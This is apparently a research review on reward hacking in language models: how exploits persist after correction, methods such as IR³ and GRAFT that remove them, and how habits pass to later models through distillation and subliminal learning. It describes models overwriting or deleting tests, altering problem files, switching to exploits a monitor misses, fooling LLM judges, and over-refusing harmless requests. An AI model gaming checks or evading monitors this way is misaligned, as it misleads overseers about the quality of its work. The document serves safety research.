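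Another of their experiments separates knowing an exploit from tending to use it. They trained models on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described three ways to cheat on programming tasks. The trained models mentioned those tricks 25–30% of the time when asked general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0–7% for the original models. But the trained models almost never used the tricks unless a prompt encouraged them to.

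The two Olmo models learned to use the tricks reliably during reinforcement learning without any hints in the prompt. Two GPT-OSS models did so only when the prompt described the tricks, although that prompt also asked them not to cheat. A correction that removes only the tendency to use the tricks may therefore leave knowledge that speeds up relearning, at least in some models. The GPT-OSS results also show why a developer should restore the old prompt as well as the old loophole when measuring the reopened rate.

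### Retraining against an inferred reward

Correcting a model in place requires a repaired reward, which is difficult to make if nobody knows what was wrong with the old one. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) infer the fault from the model's behaviour. They train a second network to distinguish the model's answers after reinforcement learning from its answers before. The network's scores approximate the reward that would explain the change. In tests where the researchers knew the real reward, the scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with it.

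A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features, then divides each score into parts. Some features might respond to useful detail and others to padding or needless caveats. The developer supplies perhaps 100 to 500 known examples of the exploit. Features that raise the score by an unusually large amount on those examples count as hacking features, and the rest form the clean reward.

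Beigi and colleagues tried four ways of continuing to train the model. The first ignores the hacking features, the second subtracts them from the reward as a penalty, and the third caps how much they contribute. The fourth, which takes the least compute, has the model produce several answers to each prompt and then imitate the one with the highest clean reward after the penalty. The first two methods also include a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its current behaviour.

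One experiment measured the gap between the score from a flawed reward and a more accurate measure of quality, where a smaller gap means less exploitation. Another experiment used models that had learned to refuse too many requests.

| Training | Gap between flawed and accurate scores | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original flawed reward | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Hacking features ignored | 0.62 | 10.8% |
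| Hacking features penalised | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Hacking features capped | 0.45 | 8.8% |
| Imitation of the best answers | 0.71 | 11.5% |

Penalising the exploit worked better than withdrawing its reward, much as re-scoring exploits can work better than discarding them. The penalty closed 78% of the gap, and the model became slightly better at refusing genuinely harmful requests. The model's general capabilities stayed within 3% of the original model's.

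These figures are better evidence of correction than a low exploit rate on a locked test file would be. Locking the file can lower the rate without changing the model, whereas a model can still pad its answer or refuse a harmless request in almost any conversation. However, the main results do not cover how quickly the model relearns the exploits. The method also relies on known examples, so an exploit that nobody has noticed could remain in what counts as the clean reward.

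### Whether a trait fades when its reward is gone

An exploit may persist after training stops rewarding it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked it across several models and training methods. If these pressures determine how common a trait is, removing a reward removes only one of them, and the trait will fade only if the remaining pressures work against it.

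A separate paper from Cambridge gives a formula that makes this precise. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a trait's average level changes during training according to the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

change in trait level = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs)

Here s is how strongly an attempt shows the trait, and ω is the attempt's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if attempts that show the trait tend to become more likely. Δs is any change in an attempt's own trait score. An update doesn't change whether a given attempt overwrites a test, for example, so for an exploit Δs is zero and only the covariance matters.

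If an attempt either uses the exploit or doesn't, and a share p of attempts use it, the formula becomes:

change in exploit rate = p × (1 − p) × (average ω of exploits − average ω of other attempts)

Suppose half of a model's attempts overwrite the tests, and an update multiplies the probability of those attempts by 0.9 and the probability of the others by 1.1. The exploit rate falls by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5 percentage points. At an exploit rate of 1%, the same 0.2 difference between the multipliers lowers the rate by only 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.2 percentage points.

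Correction would more or less stop once the exploit became rare, even though in theory its rate keeps shrinking by about a fifth per update. The algorithm learns from the attempts it samples, and at an exploit rate of 1 in 10,000, about 97% of batches of 256 attempts contain no exploit, so there is usually no bad score to learn from. The remaining rate would be too low to notice but perhaps much higher than in a model that never had the exploit.

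Whether the exploit becomes rarer depends on how the developer closed the loophole. If the model still tries the exploit and those attempts score lower than its others, training makes it less frequent. If the developer removes the faulty environment, training there can no longer reduce the exploit. Training on other tasks could still change how often the model uses it, but the formula gives no reason to expect a decrease.

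A trait can grow even under a correct reward if it accompanies success. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a user's suggested answer in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. The change closely matched the covariance formula.

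The same process could preserve reward seeking after a developer has repaired the grader. A model that reasons carefully about what the grader rewards will often score well under an accurate grader too, so that reasoning will often appear in high-scoring answers. Training would then remove the exploit but leave the reward seeking unchanged or strengthen it. This is a prediction from the formula, and Soubki and colleagues did not test it on a model with a corrected exploit.

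### Easy reversal or suppression

The evidence that bad behaviour is easy to reverse is strongest in situations like those in the corrective training. A hundred or so good examples can remove malicious answers, and retraining with a better reward can more than halve unnecessary refusals. The evidence that correction only suppresses the behaviour comes mostly from situations it did not cover, such as agentic work after chat-style training. Both can be true of the same model, and quick reversal may be a sign of suppression, because changing only the situations in which a behaviour appears requires less change to the model than removing whatever produces it.

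Research on making models forget facts shows how relearning can distinguish between these possibilities. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger took models that had apparently forgotten a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. They then tested the models on the rest, which the models could not have inferred from the first group. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

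A developer could adapt this test to exploits. If a model had learned both to overwrite tests and to exit before they ran, and the developer had trained away both, the developer could reward only the overwriting again and watch for early exits. This would show whether a broader disposition had survived. If early exits came back sooner than they first appeared in a model that had never learned either exploit, the correction had probably suppressed the disposition more than it had removed it. But facts and dispositions may behave differently, so the 88% is not an estimate of how much of an exploit would return.

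The length of the original training probably also matters. OpenAI's misaligned models had learned from a fairly small set of examples, whereas a production model may earn reward from an exploit for weeks while learning many other things. Researchers could measure this effect by rewarding an exploit for different lengths of time. For each length, they would correct one copy of the model in place and roll another back, then reopen the loophole and count the updates until each copy hacks again.

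Fast relearning matters because a model corrected in place will probably train in another faulty environment later, and that environment could reward the old exploit again. When Anthropic froze its training environments in April 2026, it had to repair more than a tenth of them before using them again, and its new checks still missed some faults. If the model retains even a slight tendency to try the exploit in such an environment, it could relearn it before anyone notices.

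## Confining exploits to parameters that can be removed

Correcting a trained model in place is difficult because the same weights hold the exploit and everything useful the model has learned. A developer can keep the two apart by adding spare parameters before training, steering what the model learns from exploits into those parameters, and deleting them at the end. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*.

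*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the underlying method, which lets a developer choose which training examples update which part of a network. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight, and gradient routing blocks some of those changes. The paper tested the method in reinforcement learning only on a tiny model that moved around a grid. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) later used it to isolate dangerous knowledge in modules that a developer can switch off. Anthropic, which took part in the later work, has not applied the method to any Claude model and warns that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

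### How GRAFT routes updates

Ward and colleagues freeze the weights of a trained language model and add two small networks, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter, to every layer. The adapters initially have no effect, and further training changes only them. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the adapters together have about 0.7% as many parameters as the model.

The model attempts each task with both adapters switched on. The grader scores the attempts, and a monitor flags suspected exploits. The flag determines which adapter learns from the episode:

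| Episode | Adapters in use | Adapters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as an exploit | both | forget only, at double strength |
| Not flagged | both | both |
| From a second, exploit-free environment | retain only | retain only |

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter and deploys the model with the retain adapter alone.

The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gains nothing by switching to an exploit that the monitor would miss. The double strength serves the same purpose. Without it, the push towards a flagged exploit would be halved, because a flagged episode updates only one of two equally large adapters. Training would then favour exploits that escaped the monitor, as if the monitor had imposed a small penalty.

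The advantages need adjusting too. If the monitor flags both exploits in the earlier group of two honest passes, two exploits and four failures, ordinary GRPO gives the honest passes +1 and the failures −1. The retain adapter would learn from two passes and four failures, so the negative advantages would outweigh the positive ones. GRAFT instead subtracts the mean reward of the six unflagged attempts, 0.33, while still dividing by the standard deviation of all eight, 0.5. The passes get +1.33 and the failures −0.67, so the advantages sum to zero across the six attempts. The exploits also get +1.33, but only the forget adapter learns from them.

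If training consisted only of these episodes, the retain adapter would never be used alone until deployment, and the model might come to depend on the forget adapter for ordinary competence. A small share of training therefore takes place in the second environment, with the forget adapter switched off. Rewarding an exploit there would train it directly into the retain adapter and make it more common in later episodes, so this environment should contain no exploits.

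### An arithmetic task with three exploits

The main experiment used the arithmetic task from *Countdown-Code*. The model receives some numbers, such as 44, 19 and 35, and a target, such as 98. It has to write an expression that reaches the target using each number once, in this case 44 + 19 + 35. It returns two files, one containing the problem and its answer, the other containing the test.

This gives the model three ways to cheat. It can rewrite the test so that every answer passes. It can delete only the rules about which numbers to use, then give "98" as its expression. Or it can leave the test alone and change the numbers or the target in the problem file. Researchers can still check its arithmetic against the original problem, so they know exactly how often it cheats.

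The monitor in Ward and colleagues' experiment flagged only tests that always pass, which is a serious limitation because different models find different exploits. In *Countdown-Code*, the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct cheated only in the problem file, where this monitor would have missed it.

Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the task for 200 steps. Penalising flagged episodes ended the visible exploit, but the model then used another in about 26% of episodes. With GRAFT, deleting the forget adapter left a combined exploit rate of 1.6%, compared with 4.7% for the untrained model. Honest performance rose from 60.2% before training to 79.2%, so the deletion preserved much of the useful learning.

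Judging by its monitor's flags, the penalised model appeared not to cheat. Ward and colleagues imagined a developer who could see only the faulty grader's reward and the rate of flagged exploits, and who chose the trained model with the highest reward minus twice that rate. With the GRAFT models excluded, the developer would have picked a penalised model that cheated in 28% of episodes.

The same models also cheated on programming problems from LeetCode when they could edit the tests. The table gives percentages, and the last column shows the average share of hidden tests that the submitted code passed.

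| Model | Tests that always pass | Answers copied from the visible test | All exploits | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.0 | 8.8 | 11.5 | 28.7 |
| No countermeasure | 19.2 | 31.2 | 62.9 | 19.5 |
| Penalty | 0.4 | 28.8 | 39.3 | 25.5 |
| GRAFT before deletion | 3.2 | 30.8 | 39.6 | 27.2 |
| GRAFT after deletion | 0.1 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 31.3 |

The penalised models had almost stopped using the one exploit that their monitor could detect, but they still cheated more than three times as often as the untrained model. The exact figure is uncertain because only three models were penalised and their results varied a lot.

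The last two rows are more surprising. Copying expected answers into the code is impossible in the Countdown task, so no model had earned reward for it there. GRAFT's models still did it on LeetCode, and deletion brought the rate back to about the untrained level. The forget adapter therefore seems to have held something broader than a single trick, though not very broad. In four of five further variants, whose prompts looked less like the training task, the models cheated about as little as the untrained model even before deletion, and deletion lowered their honest performance by 3 to 7 percentage points.

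GRAFT's exploit-free environment also consisted of LeetCode problems, which may have helped it in this comparison. Models trained only on those clean problems did better still, passing 46.4% of the hidden tests and cheating no more than the untrained model. If a developer already has a clean environment close enough to the real task, training only there may work better.

GRAFT's lead also depended on how much of the training was exploitable. When Ward and colleagues closed the loopholes on half the Countdown problems, every method reached roughly the same honest performance. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model to cheat during training and drops the instruction afterwards, then also matched GRAFT on exploits.

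### Six small environments

Ward and colleagues repeated the comparison with SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model, in six simple environments. In one, the model answers questions about household objects and mistakenly gets a small bonus for words such as "actually" and "indeed". "A banana is yellow" earns 1 point, while "A banana is actually yellow" and "A banana is indeed yellow" each earn 1.1. The monitor flags "actually" but doesn't recognise "indeed". In another, the model can earn reward by copying out a list it was supposed to sort, and the monitor misses this if the model puts commas between the numbers.

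When flagged answers were penalised or discarded, the models ended up using the hidden forms of the exploits almost exclusively. Models trained with GRAFT used both visible and hidden forms until the removable parameters were deleted, and then cheated less than models trained with any other method. They still cheated less than penalised models when the monitor flagged only a random half, quarter or tenth of the exploits it could recognise, but they were often worse at the intended task.

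The results are evidence that GRAFT can help in environments where penalties fail. The researchers picked such environments and did not measure how common they are in practice.

The small environments also exposed some failures:

- Without the exploit-free episodes, honest performance fell almost to zero in two environments and below the untrained model's in a third. On the Countdown task, leaving them out had made no significant difference.
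- In an environment about addition, swapping the words that the monitor could and could not recognise left the model cheating about 60% of the time after deletion. Before the swap, the monitor could recognise about four-fifths of the exploits that the untrained model produced. Afterwards it could recognise only about a fifth.
- In a harder version of the sorting task, the model could not tell which prompts rewarded copying, so it copied every list. With no sorted lists among its attempts, neither adapter could learn to sort. A penalty did slightly better here, because it made sorting worth trying.

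### Learning from another model's exploits

In a larger test, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate stored episodes of stronger models working through multi-step coding tasks. Half of the episodes contained exploits. The researchers labelled a random fifth of those, and only the forget adapter learned from them. The unlabelled exploits made up about 44% of the remaining episodes.

The researchers then gave the model 99 new tasks with loopholes and told it to look for them. This comes close to measuring the reopened rate, because the loopholes were open and the prompt invited the model to use them. After deletion, the GRAFT model used no exploits. The untrained model used them on roughly 30% of tasks, as did a model trained on data with every exploit removed. When the researchers trained with the same two adapters but let every episode update both, the rate was about 80%, so the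 routing caused the difference.

Zero cases in 99 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The model was also ignoring an explicit instruction, which a developer might not want. It is unclear why GRAFT did better than perfect filtering. Deletion alone can't explain it, because the underlying frozen model still cheats when told to. The retain adapter must have learned to suppress that tendency, perhaps because it had to counteract the forget adapter on the honest episodes.

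Real filters may do worse than the perfect filter in this comparison. Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that removing examples of an unwanted trait from training data often fails to remove the trait.

Without the instruction to cheat, GRAFT's advantage mostly disappeared. Nearly every method had an exploit rate below about 5%, and the version without routing solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. Each method had only one training run, so small differences mean little.

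### Why deletion reaches exploits the monitor missed

When the monitor misses an exploit, training on it updates both adapters, so some of the exploit should remain after the deletion. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why so little remains.

The model may never try the hidden exploits, because a hidden exploit adds little if a visible one already earns full reward. This happened on the Countdown task, where the model settled on tests that always pass and the other exploits did not emerge. It cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the small models used hidden exploits throughout training, and Qwen3-32B learned from a fixed set of episodes.

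Hidden exploits may also cause smaller updates, because training changes a model less when the behaviour being reinforced is already likely. For a yes-or-no choice that the model makes with probability p, the update towards repeating it is proportional to 1 − p. If the forget adapter has raised the probability of cheating from 1% to 90%, this factor falls from 0.99 to 0.10 for each further exploit, and the retain adapter receives a smaller update.

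The remaining possibility is absorption, in which the forget adapter takes up most of the update because it already contains the relevant features. Cloud and colleagues saw something similar when they confined what a language model learned about the word "California" to one number in its internal activity. After training, the words most closely associated with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed there. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models on English and Spanish stories and routed the Spanish to a few designated parameters. The Spanish stories they left unlabelled still mainly changed those parameters.

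The evidence of absorption is weak for GRAFT. Ward and colleagues looked for the same separation in their small environments and did not clearly find it. If GRAFT works mainly because the model never tries hidden exploits, it gives developers less protection when visible exploits are rare or earn little reward.

### Deletion compared with rollback

Nobody has compared GRAFT with rollback directly. Rolling Qwen3-8B back to the start of the Countdown training would have restored the untrained model. GRAFT's model cheated less than the untrained model, solved more problems honestly and needed no retraining. But on this task a developer could lock the files after a rollback and train again, which might work as well or better. GRAFT is more useful when nobody can close the loophole or reliably detect its use.

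A rollback requires a clean checkpoint, which is hard to identify when an exploit develops gradually. GRAFT avoids that problem because the developer deletes the same adapter no matter when the exploit began. But the adapters and a monitor have to be in place from the start, and the monitor has to catch at least some related exploits, which is demanding. For example, a monitor that looked only for altered tests would have missed the notes that Mythos Preview wrote to absent reviewers, and both adapters would have learned the habit. A rollback can remove such a habit even if nobody thought to look for it.

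GRAFT could similarly fail to confine reward seeking, because the retain adapter can learn it from honest, unflagged episodes. Ward and colleagues did not test for this.

They also did not measure relearning speed. The nearest evidence comes from Shilov and colleagues, who used routing and deletion to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to recover what it had lost, compared with 13 million for a model whose knowledge a standard unlearning method had suppressed. Models trained without the biology articles needed 85 to 92 million, so by this measure deletion was about as thorough as never teaching the subject. A rollback to before the training should achieve the same result. It is unknown whether deletion would be as thorough for a tendency to cheat.

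Hu and colleagues say they tested only small models and simple monitors. The monitors followed fixed rules, whereas developers often use language models as judges, and some trained models have learned to fool such judges by impersonating them. GRAFT also keeps rewarding exploits, so the model continues to cheat throughout training. This would be dangerous in an environment connected to real systems.

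Checkpoint rollback and adapters could work together. After finding an exploit, a developer could return to a clean checkpoint, attach the adapters, and build a monitor from the stored exploits, as Wong and colleagues did with their probe. The rollback would remove what the model had already learned, and the forget adapter could hold what it learned afterward from any faulty environments the developer had failed to repair. Ward and colleagues attached their adapters to models that had finished their original training, so starting from a checkpoint should be feasible, but this combination is untested.

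## How learned habits pass to later models

Deleting an adapter or restoring a checkpoint fixes only one model. By then, that model may have written examples or tasks, chosen between answers, or assigned scores that help train a later model. The later model can pick up a habit from this material without ever training in the faulty environment.

### The goblins in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

The best-documented case is the habit OpenAI's models developed of mentioning goblins. OpenAI first saw it clearly in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to count those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

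The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time staff found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per answer as other responses.

OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs on the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these creatures higher.

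That reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of creatures became more common under that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it, though from a much lower level. If they tripled in Nerdy answers, for example, they roughly tripled in ordinary answers too.

OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then strengthened the habit. The model mentioned goblins more often because training rewarded it for doing so. Some of its answers then became examples for models to imitate, which made goblins more likely still. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI did not test the loop separately, for instance by training a copy of GPT-5.5 without those examples, so nobody knows how much of the habit came from them.

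OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in the coding tool Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction there. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

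Neither the instruction nor the retirement of the personality changed any weights. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction, for users who like the goblins, and anyone who runs it can see how often the habit returns. The new reward and the filtered data can help only models that are trained on them.

This habit was harmless and unusually easy to count, since OpenAI could search for a word, but it still persisted through several releases before anyone traced it. Most exploits can't be identified by a word. For example, a filter that deleted every coding episode containing "test" would also remove most of the episodes without an exploit.

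### Four routes of inheritance

A model's habit can pass to a later model through the weights, through outputs that the later model imitates, through preference data, or through tasks and scores. Rolling back the older model fully blocks only the first route, and only if the later model also starts from a clean checkpoint.

| Route | What carries the habit | Effect of rolling back the older model |
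|---|---|---|
| Continuing from the same weights | The weights | Closes the route if the successor starts from the restored checkpoint |
| Imitating outputs | Stored answers and reasoning | Stops new examples from the faulty model but leaves the old ones |
| Reusing preference data | Stored choices between answers | Leaves the old choices |
| Writing or checking tasks | Tests, tasks and scores | Helps with later work if the restored model takes over |

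Whether a successor inherits an exploit in its weights depends on when it branches off from the older model. Suppose an exploit appears on day 20 of training and the successor branches off on day 30. If the developer finds the exploit on day 40 and returns the older model to day 19, the successor's weights still reflect ten days of training with the exploit, so it needs its own rollback.

Preference data consists of pairs of answers, each marked to show which answer is better. Developers use it to train a preference model or a language model directly. If the marks favour answers containing notes to an absent reviewer, like those Mythos Preview wrote, the next model can learn to write such notes even though nobody has restored the original reward. Deleting the older model's answers from other datasets would not prevent this, because the marks would still favour such notes.

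An older model that scores another model's answers can also spread faults it doesn't have. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained writes answers and another model, which may be older, scores them by how likely it would have been to write the same text. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a case in which the scoring model, Qwen3-4B, gave high scores to rare, faulty answers. Training then amplified them until the trained model's performance collapsed. Two other scoring models led to a similar failure. Training recovered when the researchers identified the faulty answers and excluded them from the updates.

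### Exploits in one example out of 80

*Countdown-Code* measures what happens when a few of the examples a model imitates contain exploits. The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini at the arithmetic task and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the test, though nobody had asked it to cheat. Those attempts also passed, so they were kept, and they made up about 1.2% of the examples, or roughly 190.

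Only two of eight models learned to cheat when they went straight into reinforcement learning. The researchers had the other six imitate o4-mini's examples first. These models still almost never cheated right after the imitation stage, but several learned to cheat within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96.3% of problems. A developer who tested Qwen between the two stages would have found almost nothing wrong, because the imitation had mainly changed how quickly the model would learn the exploit later.

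The successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also inherited o4-mini's method of cheating, which was to overwrite the test, and used it in nearly all its exploits. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without any examples, did so only in the problem file.

On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the trained models cheated differently, by copying expected answers from visible tests into their code. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed those tests, the share of exploits rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after imitation and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning. These figures are less certain than those for the arithmetic task because a language model was used to identify the exploits.

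Some models resisted. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To find out whether they had simply seen too few exploits, the researchers trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples with different shares of exploits:

| Model | Exploit rate after RL, with 5% exploits in the examples | With 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45–52% |
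| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45–52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80%, reached sooner |

Llama-3.2-3B cheated far more after imitating 100 exploits among 2,000 examples than after imitating about 190 among 15,599. The share of exploits therefore seems to matter more than their number, although the larger set also gave the model more training overall. Diluting the exploits with clean examples may still not work, because Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that a fixed number of deliberately poisoned examples was enough to corrupt a model whatever the size of the dataset. *Countdown-Code* suggests that its own, much smaller models may be less sensitive to bad examples.

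Inheritance also varies between model families. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on some of 26 types of exploit and testing them on the rest. GPT-OSS models readily used exploits they had not been trained on, while Qwen 3 models did so significantly only when the prompt asked them to cheat.

In *Countdown-Code*, removing the exploits before imitation kept cheating near zero and left the model solving about 78% of problems honestly, more than with any other countermeasure. But the researchers could check every answer exactly against the original puzzle, which real coding data rarely allows, as the patches that passed weak tests in *Auditing Reward Hackability* show.

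### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Removing every exploit from the training data may not stop a model from learning to cheat. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) reports that a model trained only on honest answers still learned to cheat more. Each coding problem came with one incorrect test, so a solution could pass all the tests only by treating that case specially. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that meant adding a special case, and it cheated 28% of the time.

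They then sampled ten solutions to each problem and kept only honest ones. They checked these by hand and removed two or three exploits that an automated judge had missed, which left 146 examples. Training GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the instruction to cheat made it cheat more than before on new problems of the same kind, while the same training with the instruction left in made it cheat less.

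The likely cause is the reasoning before the answers. In half of the examples the model mentioned the tests, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that a test was wrong. In one example, it considered adding a special condition for the incorrect results, then wrote the correct function. Training a model to imitate an example makes every part of it more likely, including that thought. If the training prompts omit the instruction that suggested cheating, the model learns to consider cheating unprompted rather than in response to a suggestion.

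The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples:

- GPT-4o cheated more after training without the instruction.
- GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with, cheated less.
- All of them cheated more than copies trained with the instruction still in the prompt.

The results for GPT-4.1 suggest that honest examples can help a model that cheats often. But when the model rarely cheats, the reasoning in the examples can influence it more than the answers do.

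This evidence comes from one kind of coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers did not train a model on the answers alone, which would have shown whether the reasoning was necessary. They also think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack rewards today. An instruction prompted the suspicious reasoning in their experiment, but in a successor's training data it would have to come from the older model's own tendencies. A developer could check for this by comparing how often the affected model and an earlier checkpoint discuss the tests in their honest episodes. But no search can find reasoning that an older model has learned to leave out, which was Redwood's concern about successors of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

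### Traits in data that looks unrelated

Some habits can pass between models through data that would look innocent even to a careful reader. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. One model, the teacher, is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers delete any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. A second model, the student, trains on what remains without seeing the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may then choose cats.

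In the original experiments, the trait did not pass between models with different origins. The theory behind them explains why shared starting weights help. Suppose teacher and student start out identical, and learning a trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. The student then takes a small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on some prompts. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in those outputs. The outputs of the two models differ by about Jd, and gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student by s = ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. Therefore:

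s · d = η × |Jd|² ≥ 0

The product s · d can't be negative, whatever the prompts are about, so the student can't move away from the teacher. Even training it to match lists of numbers therefore tends to pull it towards the teacher's weights. The argument covers only one small step and does not guarantee that the trait itself will appear. It also fails if the models start from different weights, because the same change in outputs may then require an unrelated change in weights.

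Later work found that shared starting weights are not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, passed animal preferences through lists of numbers between versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The last column covers only students that chose the animal more often than every control.

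| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Statistical tests showed that chance could not explain any of these rows. The preference also passed between models of different sizes and designs, but the transfer was usually far weaker than between copies of the same model. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student became worse at ordinary text.

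To find what carries the preference, Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number appeared about as often as in the teacher's outputs. These lists still passed on 40–92% of the preference in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo, another model family. A filter that checks examples one at a time cannot detect a signal that exists only in how often numbers appear across thousands of examples.

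Preferences can also pass through scores. In another experiment, the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied only the probabilities it would have given to each next token, so there was no teacher-written text to filter. A preference for bears still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. A grader that gives one score per episode conveys much less information, so the result doesn't show that graders pass on their habits in the same way.

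The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students with low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights frozen, as GRAFT's do. The preference was strongest with adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when training could change all the weights. It also depended on the prompt: one student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time under the prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with an empty prompt. The original model mentioned them 8.9% of the time.

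Researchers disagree about whether the effect occurs when training changes all the weights, which matters because developers often train large models that way. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect only with low-rank training, but Tang and colleagues obtained it in Pythia-160M while changing all the weights. They needed a much higher learning rate for the simple optimizer they used, so some of the earlier failures may be due to the training settings.

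Most of this research studies models' favourite animals, which are easy to measure. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) shows the effect on seven new tasks. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares 30 traits and finds that related ones tend to transfer together, though the strength of individual effects varies a lot. Neither result establishes that a habit of overwriting tests would pass to a later model through unrelated data.

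### Reusing data after a rollback

Rollback may create the conditions in which hidden transfer is strongest. If a developer discards three days of training, the restored checkpoint has nearly the same weights as the model that produced the discarded episodes. Reusing the episodes in which the model didn't use the exploit would avoid having to generate new ones, but it would also train the restored model on the outputs of a near-copy that had learned the exploit.

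The success of filtering in *Countdown-Code* is only limited reassurance, because its examples came from o4-mini and the models that imitated them came from other developers, so any hidden transfer was probably weak. A company that trains a successor on its own model's outputs may see results closer to the first row of the table for Pythia than to the last.

Rewriting the examples may not remove the risk either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that hidden traits can survive faithful paraphrasing and can pass through preference data selected in the right way. The paper therefore adds a KL penalty to the training instead of changing the data. GRAFT also uses contaminated data and is designed to confine what the model learns from it.

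*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* proposes a way to find an inherited trait without knowing what to look for. A teacher's hidden trait should change its students' weights in nearly the same direction whichever dataset carries it, while the changes from learning each task differ. Averaging the weight changes from several datasets therefore cancels much of the task-specific part and preserves the part due to the trait. The average also contains any general skill that all the datasets teach, which still has to be separated from the trait, and nobody has shown that the method can find a reward exploit.

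To test directly whether an exploit can pass through honest solutions, researchers could take a model that has learned to overwrite tests, lock the test file, and collect the model's honest solutions. They would train one copy of a restored checkpoint on these solutions and a second copy on equally good solutions from a model that never had the exploit. They would then unlock the file and compare how quickly each copy learns to overwrite tests. If the first copy learned sooner, even perfectly filtered episodes would be unsafe to reuse.

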